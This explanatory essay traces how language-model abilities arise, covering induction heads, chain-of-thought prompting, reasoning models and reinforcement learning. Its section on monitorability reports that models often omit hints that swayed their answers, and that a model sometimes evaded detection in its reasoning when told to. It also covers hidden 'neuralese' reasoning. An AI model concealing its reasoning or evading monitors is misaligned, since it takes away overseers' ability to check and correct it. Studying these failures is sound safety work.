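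Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, took the analysis further with an even simpler model. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the list of numbers that represents each item, so with D = 100 there are 280,000. They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training, assuming that the weights start at zero, that every update uses the whole distribution of data, and that the data has no preferred direction.

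In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and these corresponded to marking, matching and copying. A model that could adjust only those three learned the task in almost the same way, and slightly faster.

The model learned copying first, then matching, then marking, which is the reverse of the order in which the finished model carries them out. Copying came first because even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which contains a trace of the right answer. The time needed to learn all three steps grew with the square of the number of examples in the context.

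Singh and colleagues also found that removing heads one at a time, the usual way of testing what a head does, can make important heads look unimportant. Their model formed several induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. But the strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy alone, and so could the remaining heads together.

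### What the training data has to contain

The same architecture can learn to use context or fail to, depending on the training data. Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled characters from the world's alphabets, followed by an unlabelled character to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or look back at the examples. They then tested the models on new characters with arbitrary labels, which the models could only classify by using the examples.

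In-context learning was stronger when the data was bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence and then not for a while. It was also stronger when there were more kinds of character (1,600 instead of 100) and when the same character could have different labels in different sequences. Natural language has similar properties. A rare surname may appear ten times on one page and never again, and many words change meaning with context.

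Models that learned more from context generally memorized less, and some lost their in-context learning as training went on. Models could both memorize and learn from context well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as with words in English. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one step at a time, didn't acquire in-context learning from the same data. The ability therefore depended on two design choices, the architecture and the data, though neither contained the procedure for learning from context.

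Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition is needed for induction heads to form. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of frequency (the share of tokens that had already appeared in the sequence) and reliability (how often such a token was followed by the same token as before). When frequency was 10%, induction heads formed if reliability was 30% or more, but not at 20%. When reliability was 10%, they never formed, however often tokens repeated.

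In another experiment, the researchers removed any tendency for one word to affect the next. No head then reached a high prefix-matching score, even when they forced word pairs to repeat very often, although they found traces of similar behaviour using other measures. This supports the earlier argument that a transformer trained on shuffled documents wouldn't develop induction heads.

### Other accounts of in-context learning

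By 2025 there was good reason to doubt that induction heads are the main mechanism models use to learn a task from examples. Another candidate is function vector heads, which represent what the task is. A prompt might list "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and then give "early:". Researchers can average the output of certain heads over many such prompts and add the result to the model's calculations on a prompt with no useful examples. The model then tends to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that only some of the heads involved were also induction heads.

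*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. For each of 19 tasks, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten worked examples and one new question, and then disabled different groups of heads. Many heads score fairly high on both measures, so they repeated the test for each kind while leaving on the heads that ranked highest on the other kind's measure.

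Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. In models above 1 billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. But induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the models when measured as Olsson and colleagues had done, by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Much of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of measure, because the two groups had used "in-context learning" for different abilities: predicting the rest of a long document better, and working out a task from ten examples.

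Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern in their models with 3 billion weights. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for the improvement between early and late tokens. Even these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in the development of function vector heads, which represent tasks. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 updates and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. They suggested that the simpler procedure helps the model learn the more complex one, and proposed testing this by suppressing induction heads during training.

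Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion weights on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the training objective every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and its training showed no sudden change. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, so the result wasn't simply due to less training signal.

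The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that required producing an answer rather than copying one, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The altered model scored 19.5% on average and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. Like the ordinary model, it had developed function vector heads.

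The main results come from one training run of each kind, though a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. The experiment shows that a model can learn this kind of task from examples without the sudden change. It doesn't prove that a model could do without induction heads entirely, because the altered model still had some weak ones.

Induction heads also matter for other uses of context. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, asked models to recall items in their original order, and found that removing induction heads hurt recall more than removing random heads. But attention heads may not be the whole mechanism even for plain copying. In the smallest model that *Reading Without a Reader* examined, disabling the top induction head reduced the copying score by 1.41, while disabling the feed-forward network in the same layer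 reduced it by 2.16.

Other theories describe what the calculation achieves rather than which heads carry it out. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, a transformer in effect performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. In the other, it learns from its prediction errors, so rarer items have more influence. A third theory treats the process as Bayesian inference, in which the examples shift the model's probabilities towards one explanation of the text. These theories may be compatible with the induction-head account. For example, a model could make a Bayesian estimate using a head that counts what followed each earlier "Ivo".

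Researchers disagree about whether the examples in a prompt teach the model something new or only help it locate a task it already knows. If they only help it locate a task, a developer could in principle find the ability by testing the finished model thoroughly enough, but if they teach, a user's prompt can add abilities after testing ends. Olsson and colleagues point out that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate, and that even a task the model already knew could be an unwelcome surprise.

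### What a developer could have known

Before training, someone reading the code could have worked out that a two-layer transformer can implement the induction circuit and that an ordinary one-layer transformer can't. But they would have had to think of the circuit first, because the code contains no rule for matching and copying.

A developer today could also estimate when the heads will form. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion weights:

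tokens until formation = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For batches of 128 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 170 million tokens, or 1,300 updates. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference. The inputs are two settings that the developer chooses in advance, so in this case someone can forecast when a learned algorithm will appear without running the model.

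The formula may need adjusting for another developer's setup. Olsson and colleagues trained small models on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192. For those settings the formula gives a little under 400 million tokens, but the jump came at 1 to 3 billion. The gap may arise because they used different data and a different tokenizer, and because the formula estimates when the heads begin to form rather than the whole period of change.

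Theory alone could also have misled the developer about when the circuit would form. According to Muşat and colleagues' analysis, longer contexts delay its formation. But Aoyama and colleagues found that with natural text, the circuit formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer, probably because each update then included more text and more repetition. Even with an accurate date, the developer wouldn't have known which tasks the model would be able to do.

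During training, anyone could have seen the bump in the loss curve, but not its cause. The test with repeated random tokens is simple to run on a saved checkpoint if the developer knows to look for induction heads and has saved checkpoints often enough. Aoyama and colleagues could not use an earlier family of OLMo models for this purpose because its first public checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens, when the heads had probably already formed. A developer who waited for a bump would also have missed the function vector heads, which strengthen gradually over most of the run.

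After training, a developer has the weights and can run ablations. With these, researchers could describe the induction circuit in small models almost completely, but the early ablations didn't settle what induction heads were for, and researchers needed another three years to distinguish them from function vector heads. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models but still works on the principle of retrieving what followed an earlier match.

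The developer could also have stopped the run just before the bump, or changed the objective to suppress the heads, though this would have made some of the model's predictions worse. After 5,000 updates, the model that Şahin and colleagues altered in this way had a loss of 3.76 on ordinary text, against 2.67 for the normal model, because it had become much worse at predicting repetition. By the end of training, though, it did nearly as well on average as the normal model on the tasks that required it to produce answers rather than copy them.

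## Chain-of-thought prompting and readable reasoning

If the examples in a prompt show the working as well as the answer, a large model will usually write out a solution to the next problem before answering it, and it then gets many more problems right. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. A person writes the prompt, and the model's weights supply the ability to carry out the steps. The text is in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it.

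### From eight examples to one sentence

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, made the method well known. The researchers tested five families of models with prompts that began with eight word problems and their written-out solutions. For comparison, they used the same eight problems with only the answers. The largest model, PaLM, had 540 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the written solutions raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to 56.9%. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for such problems, with a second model to check its answers, had reached 55%.

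The idea of writing down intermediate steps is older than chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work by Maxwell Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads", which they used mainly for problems about computer programs. Other researchers had fine-tuned models on worked solutions, but good solutions are expensive to write in large numbers, and the new method needed only eight.

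Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Even large models gained little or nothing on problems that take only one step to solve.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then sent everything back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final answer that a program could mark. These are some of their scores for a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions:

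| Test | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Is the coin still heads up after four people flip it or don't? | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| Following three objects as people swap them | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

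Some of these gains depend on how the model was asked for its answer. Guessing about the coin would be right half the time, so a score of 12.8% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with the phrase "The answer is", the coin scores were 53.8% without "Let's think step by step" and 87.8% with it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same phrase turned a rise from 12.7% to 54.8% into a small fall. The arithmetic gains were about the same with either phrase. Eight worked examples still did better than "Let's think step by step", scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

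### Why writing the steps helps

A layer of a transformer can use the results of the layers below it but not its own results. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do one after another before it has to produce a token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit the model's depth, and compares the chain of thought to the notes a person makes during a hard calculation. The model writes an intermediate result, the result becomes part of the input, and the model starts again from the bottom layer with that much of the work done. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer,

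longest chain of dependent layers = L × (T + 1).

With 60 layers and 200 written tokens, the chain grows from 60 layers to about 12,000.

State tracking is a kind of task where this matters. Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf and someone swaps them four times:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 2 and 3 | C A B D E |
| places 3 and 5 | C A E D B |
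| places 1 and 2 | A C E D B |

A model that writes out each row only has to apply one swap at a time to the row above, while a model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. The coin is easier because the model can use a shortcut: count the flips in parallel and check whether the total is odd. One of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues gave their models uses this shortcut. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for rearranging five books.

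In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and separately Guhao Feng and colleagues, proved theorems that support this intuition. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems at every input length if it has to answer immediately. The same kind of model can solve them if it writes intermediate steps. Feng and colleagues showed this for arithmetic and systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many intermediate tokens the model writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the bookshelf. If it can grow as any polynomial in that length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer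 solves in polynomial time.

These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. They also concern inputs that grow without limit. If each layer merged neighbouring swaps in pairs, 6 layers would be enough for 64 swaps and 10 layers for 1,024, so a model with 60 layers could in principle handle about 10^18 swaps, far more than any practical input would contain. In practice models fail on much shorter lists, and a developer can't use the theorems to predict the length at which they fail.

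Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed, it did about as well as with no dots. This fits the theory, because a dot carries none of the upper layers' results back to the lower ones. Having the model give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards did not help either. The model must therefore have been using the text it wrote, at least on these problems. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is in turning the story into an equation.

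### From a prompt to a habit

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked to. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow trained pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. The first public version, o1-preview, came out in 2024. Researchers at the Wharton School found in 2025 that asking reasoning models to think step by step improved accuracy marginally at best and made answers take longer.

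The habit may need very little new learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) reports higher maths scores from base models when a researcher supplies the first two tokens of each response and lets the model continue. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the tokens were a full stop with a blank line, and then "Okay". They raised its share of right answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Beginning with "Alright," raised the score of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 72% to 87%.

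To find these openings, the researchers listed the 20 that each base model was most likely to produce. They sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with every opening, then kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers. On Olmo, the chosen opening came within 1.1 percentage points of the best of the 500 they tested.

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. Their probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained Olmo models made similar predictions when given the same text. When the base model continued the trained model's openings, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

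Longer answers don't explain the improvement. With the cue, Olmo's average response grew from 4,800 tokens to 6,700. But some other openings produced responses about twice that long and scored below the model with no cue. The cue also helped when the researchers cut every response off at the same length.

The cue got its effect from Olmo's training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic worked solutions that the Olmo team added late in pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and trained the model again. The retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems when it began with "Chicken", nearly as many as with "Okay". When it had to begin with "Chicken", a model trained on the unedited sample turned one factorization problem into a problem about chicken nuggets and solved 2.4% of the problems overall.

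Seven billion weights is far below the size at which Wei and colleagues first saw any benefit from written reasoning. Their threshold seems to have been specific to the models of 2022, which had probably been trained on fewer worked solutions, rather than a minimum size for reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different tests.

The effect of opening cues isn't universal either, since Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their trained models also skipped the fine-tuning that commercial developers normally do between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds in longer pipelines.

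### Designed or discovered

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that researchers "proposed" the worked examples but "found" that a simple instruction could have the same effect. Wei and colleagues, who used worked examples, had a reason to expect their prompt to work, since they were combining two techniques that had each had some success. Kojima and colleagues compared at least 16 phrases for the instruction, and nothing in GPT-3's code or training objective would have led someone to choose one over the others.

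Both prompts are designed changes, but the researchers discovered the ability that the prompts brought out. A developer could have accurately recorded "Let's think step by step" in a change log without knowing that it would quadruple a score.

The wording of a prompt can even suggest the wrong explanation for its effect, namely that the model understands an instruction to reason and obeys it. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the late training data and trained Olmo again. With "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 6% to 17%, slightly above the 15% that the same model achieved with "Think step by step". These are low scores from a short training run, but they show that a phrase can work as a reasoning instruction because of what it appeared beside in training, whatever it means in English. A reviewer who saw only the prompt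 could not tell what it was for.

### What an overseer can learn from the text

Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but said that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They read 50 chains that had led a Google model, LaMDA, to the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 48, and in the other two the model had reached the right answer by chance. Of 50 chains that led to a wrong answer, 23 were almost correct, with an error a reader could identify, such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step.

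A chain of thought may be sound and still not show how the model reached its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. An overseer who relied on the text would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but when a problem needs more steps than its layers allow, it has to do some of the work in the text.

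A chain of thought can be useful for oversight even if it is incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious so the developer can block an action or examine it more closely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

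A model might write down something incriminating because of how developers train it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, explains that reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and changes the chain of thought only indirectly, through what it contributes to that answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If a developer also rewarded the reasoning for looking acceptable, the model might learn to leave such things out.

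To protect this property, OpenAI tried not to supervise the reasoning in training and hid the reasoning of o1-preview from users. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hid it mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it in the long term, and secondarily to make the model harder for competitors to copy. Nobody wrote the reasoning procedures that o1-preview learned, but its developers took steps to keep them readable. This gain from training came with a way to inspect the model's reasoning, which counts against the argument that only designed changes are easy to oversee.

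### Why the reasoning became less informative

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The accompanying system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and present at most output lengths.

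The same overview reports that OpenAI saw no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI took this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the theory, but the range of such tasks grows as models learn to do more in a single pass. Although Astra was less readable than its predecessor, it broke security and safety restrictions less often in the tests.

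Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. Reasoning models now work with tools, people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much more capable before they write anything.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies these causes separately. It estimates monitorability from how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Lower pretraining loss and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Both measures are imperfect, since a model that could do without the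 written steps may write them anyway. The researchers nevertheless conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

The first of these findings is the hardest for a developer to avoid, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower the loss. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower loss goes with less monitorable reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. Evidence of declining monitorability also extends beyond one company's own measurements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that when AISI tested leading models before their release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had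 expected.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows. They measure this by mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning.

In an invented example, a model complies with half of a set of requests and refuses the rest. A reader who knows only this has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model will comply with a given request. If reading the model's reasoning lets the reader predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provided about 0.53 bits of information. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable,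 and monitorability improved in all three.

The method breaks OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar argue in its defence that their reward uses no monitor that the model could learn to satisfy, and no labels for good or bad behaviour. Three deliberately altered models are little evidence for whether this holds under the amount of training commercial models receive.

### Reasoning without words

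A developer can also give a model more steps of computation without making it write more. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Running a block of 20 layers three times gives a chain of 60 layers with the weights of 20. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, Astra uses a technique that improves its performance but makes less of its thinking visible. Fortune (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, used in part of the model, and adds that it can considerably reduce the computing power each prompt needs.

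Written reasoning can carry only a little information per token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, because 2^17 is a little over 100,000. The list of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next can hold far more. A list of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each holds 80,000 bits, though a model won't use all of them for reasoning. This larger capacity might lead developers to want models to reason in such numbers directly, but it would also make the reasoning hard for overseers to follow. A looped model still writes a token after each set of loops, so it leaves readable text, but with more unseen work between the words. A model that carried its internal numbers forward instead of words would leave much less readable text. People in the field call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

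Hashim quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that if the report about Astra was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind.

It is less clear that looping caused Astra's decline. Raschka questions whether looped transformers are related to hidden chains of thought at all. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent, not to changes in architecture. OpenAI's later study found that greater intelligence and architectural changes can each improve reasoning without written steps, so either or both may have affected Astra.

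Looping is a designed change that an engineer can describe in a sentence, but how much it hinders oversight depends on what the model learns to do in the extra passes. To measure this, a developer would have to train models with and without the loop to the same pretraining loss and compare how much each can work out before writing any text.

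## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

In reinforcement learning, developers design the reward, and training produces the procedure that earns it. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or elicits ones that the base model already had. Olmo's base model performed as well as its trained version when given certain opening tokens, which suggests elicitation, but other experiments are harder to explain that way.

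### Sample, check, reinforce

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. The model writes several answers to the same problem, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in rewarded answers more likely and those in the other answers less likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch of answers.

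A common version of this method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the weights. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

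The program checks the answer but not the reasoning, so training can go badly wrong when a rare success comes from luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a small mathematics model repeatedly on a single geometry problem. The model earned its reward by stating the right number without any working. Over 58 updates, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its score on MATH-500, the set of 500 competition problems, fell from 65% to 48%. The scoring rule was the usual one, and a reviewer who read it would have had no reason to expect these results.

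The same researchers found that the base model's existing ability largely determined which problems were useful for training. They trained a model with 7 billion weights only on problems it had solved at least once in eight tries, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 36.1% to 47.6%. When they used only problems it had failed all eight times, the average fell slightly, to 35.5%.

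### Counting success over many attempts

To find out whether an ability was already there, researchers give the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The pass@k for a whole test is the average over its problems. Suppose that a test has two problems, and that training changes the chances of solving them as follows (the numbers are invented):

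| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 73.7% |

The trained model is much better on the first attempt but solves fewer problems in 64 attempts, because it has almost stopped solving problem B. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for why training can make real models worse at high values of k.

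In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With two right answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

### Evidence that training elicits abilities

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for elicitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that trained models did better than their base models when each had a few attempts, but lost that lead when each had many. They concluded that training mainly helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions it could already reach.

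Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a model with 4 billion weights. They used 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

The right-hand columns may overstate both models' ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. A correct answer among hundreds of attempts therefore doesn't prove that the model found a valid solution.

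*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after training. When the base model was sampled 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, so training wasn't needed to make them solvable. But the base model was right in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so the problems were fairly easy for it. The experiment doesn't show what training does for problems that a base model almost never solves.

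Some of the measured gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics. Du and colleagues rewarded another small model only if its answer was correct and inside a required marker. In a short training run, the share of answers that met both conditions rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers scored answers regardless of the marker, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which could easily be chance.

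A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret, showed that training had mostly strengthened patterns connected with line breaks, new steps and mathematical notation. Artificially strengthening these patterns in the untrained model raised its score under the strict rule to 19.2%, about as high as training had.

A good prompt can also produce some of the improvement that training does. In another of their comparisons, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on the school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% the trained model scored without examples. On the harder problems of MATH-500, though, the examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

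### Sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour answers it is already likely to give, a suitable way of sampling should have the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power. For example, if a model can give three answers, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to one gives 61%, 19% and 19%.

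The usual method, lowering the temperature, instead sharpens the choice of one token at a time. If the two 30% answers begin with the same token, that token has a probability of 60%. Sharpening by the same power raises this to 84%, so the model would usually miss the single most likely answer. Sharpening whole answers takes into account the answers that each first token can lead to.

A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their program writes a block of text, returns to a random position and rewrites everything from there. It keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours text to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It attempts ten of these rewrites for each block and never checks whether the answer is right.

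On MATH-500, a base model with 7 billion weights scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a lower temperature and 74.8% with the new method. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 78.5%. On a set of programming problems, the new method scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-learning version 53.7%, but this comparison favors the new method because the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. The new method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

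Favouring probable answers did not work as well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tried it on AIME with two base models and found no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, while the trained models scored 5 to 14 percentage points higher. With the 4-billion-weight model, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The approximation may fail on long solutions, but the method hasn't yet matched the results of training on difficult mathematics.

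### Evidence that training creates abilities

Du and colleagues found that their short run had stopped improving only because its schedule kept shrinking the updates. When they continued for another 2,000 updates of constant size, accuracy regardless of format rose to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that comparison. This is better evidence of improved reasoning than the short run's result, but it isn't conclusive. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems. The researchers also didn't report whether the base model could solve those problems in 64 attempts.

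Wang, Li and colleagues suggest how training could create a new ability from existing ones. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7^5). It can now sometimes solve a problem that it almost never solved before, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

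Training on the whole problem would be slow at first, because only about 2% of groups of eight answers would contain a success to reward. Training on single steps avoids this, since about 94% of groups would contain one. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore trained models on 12,800 single operations in four systems of algebra and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The systems had invented rules, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers in pretraining. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The estimated success rate on some problems rose from below 2.3% to above 12.5%, but performance on others got worse.

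Whether this counts as creation depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, it has a 27% chance of solving the five-step problem at least once in 128 tries, and a 91% chance in 1,000. Still, it is hard to say that training made rewarded answers more common, because the models never earned a reward for a chain. They improved on chains because the same weights carry out the steps in both settings.

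*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports evidence from a model's internal activity that reinforcement learning can create new capabilities. The researchers compared 29 versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, saved between the 2nd and 58th updates of training. They scored patterns of internal activity by how selectively each responded to words associated with reasoning. Thirteen patterns scored close to zero in the earliest versions and clearly above zero at the end. One responded to "we can write" before a new equation, and another to phrases that divide a problem into parts.

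The paper's claim that reinforcement learning built these patterns from scratch goes further than the evidence. The researchers had fitted their tool to the final model, so the tool could have missed an earlier form of the same pattern. A score near zero could also mean that a pattern was active but responded about equally to other words. One of the 13 patterns responds to "The final answer is", which may reflect a change in presentation like those Du and colleagues found.

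### What the model can now reach

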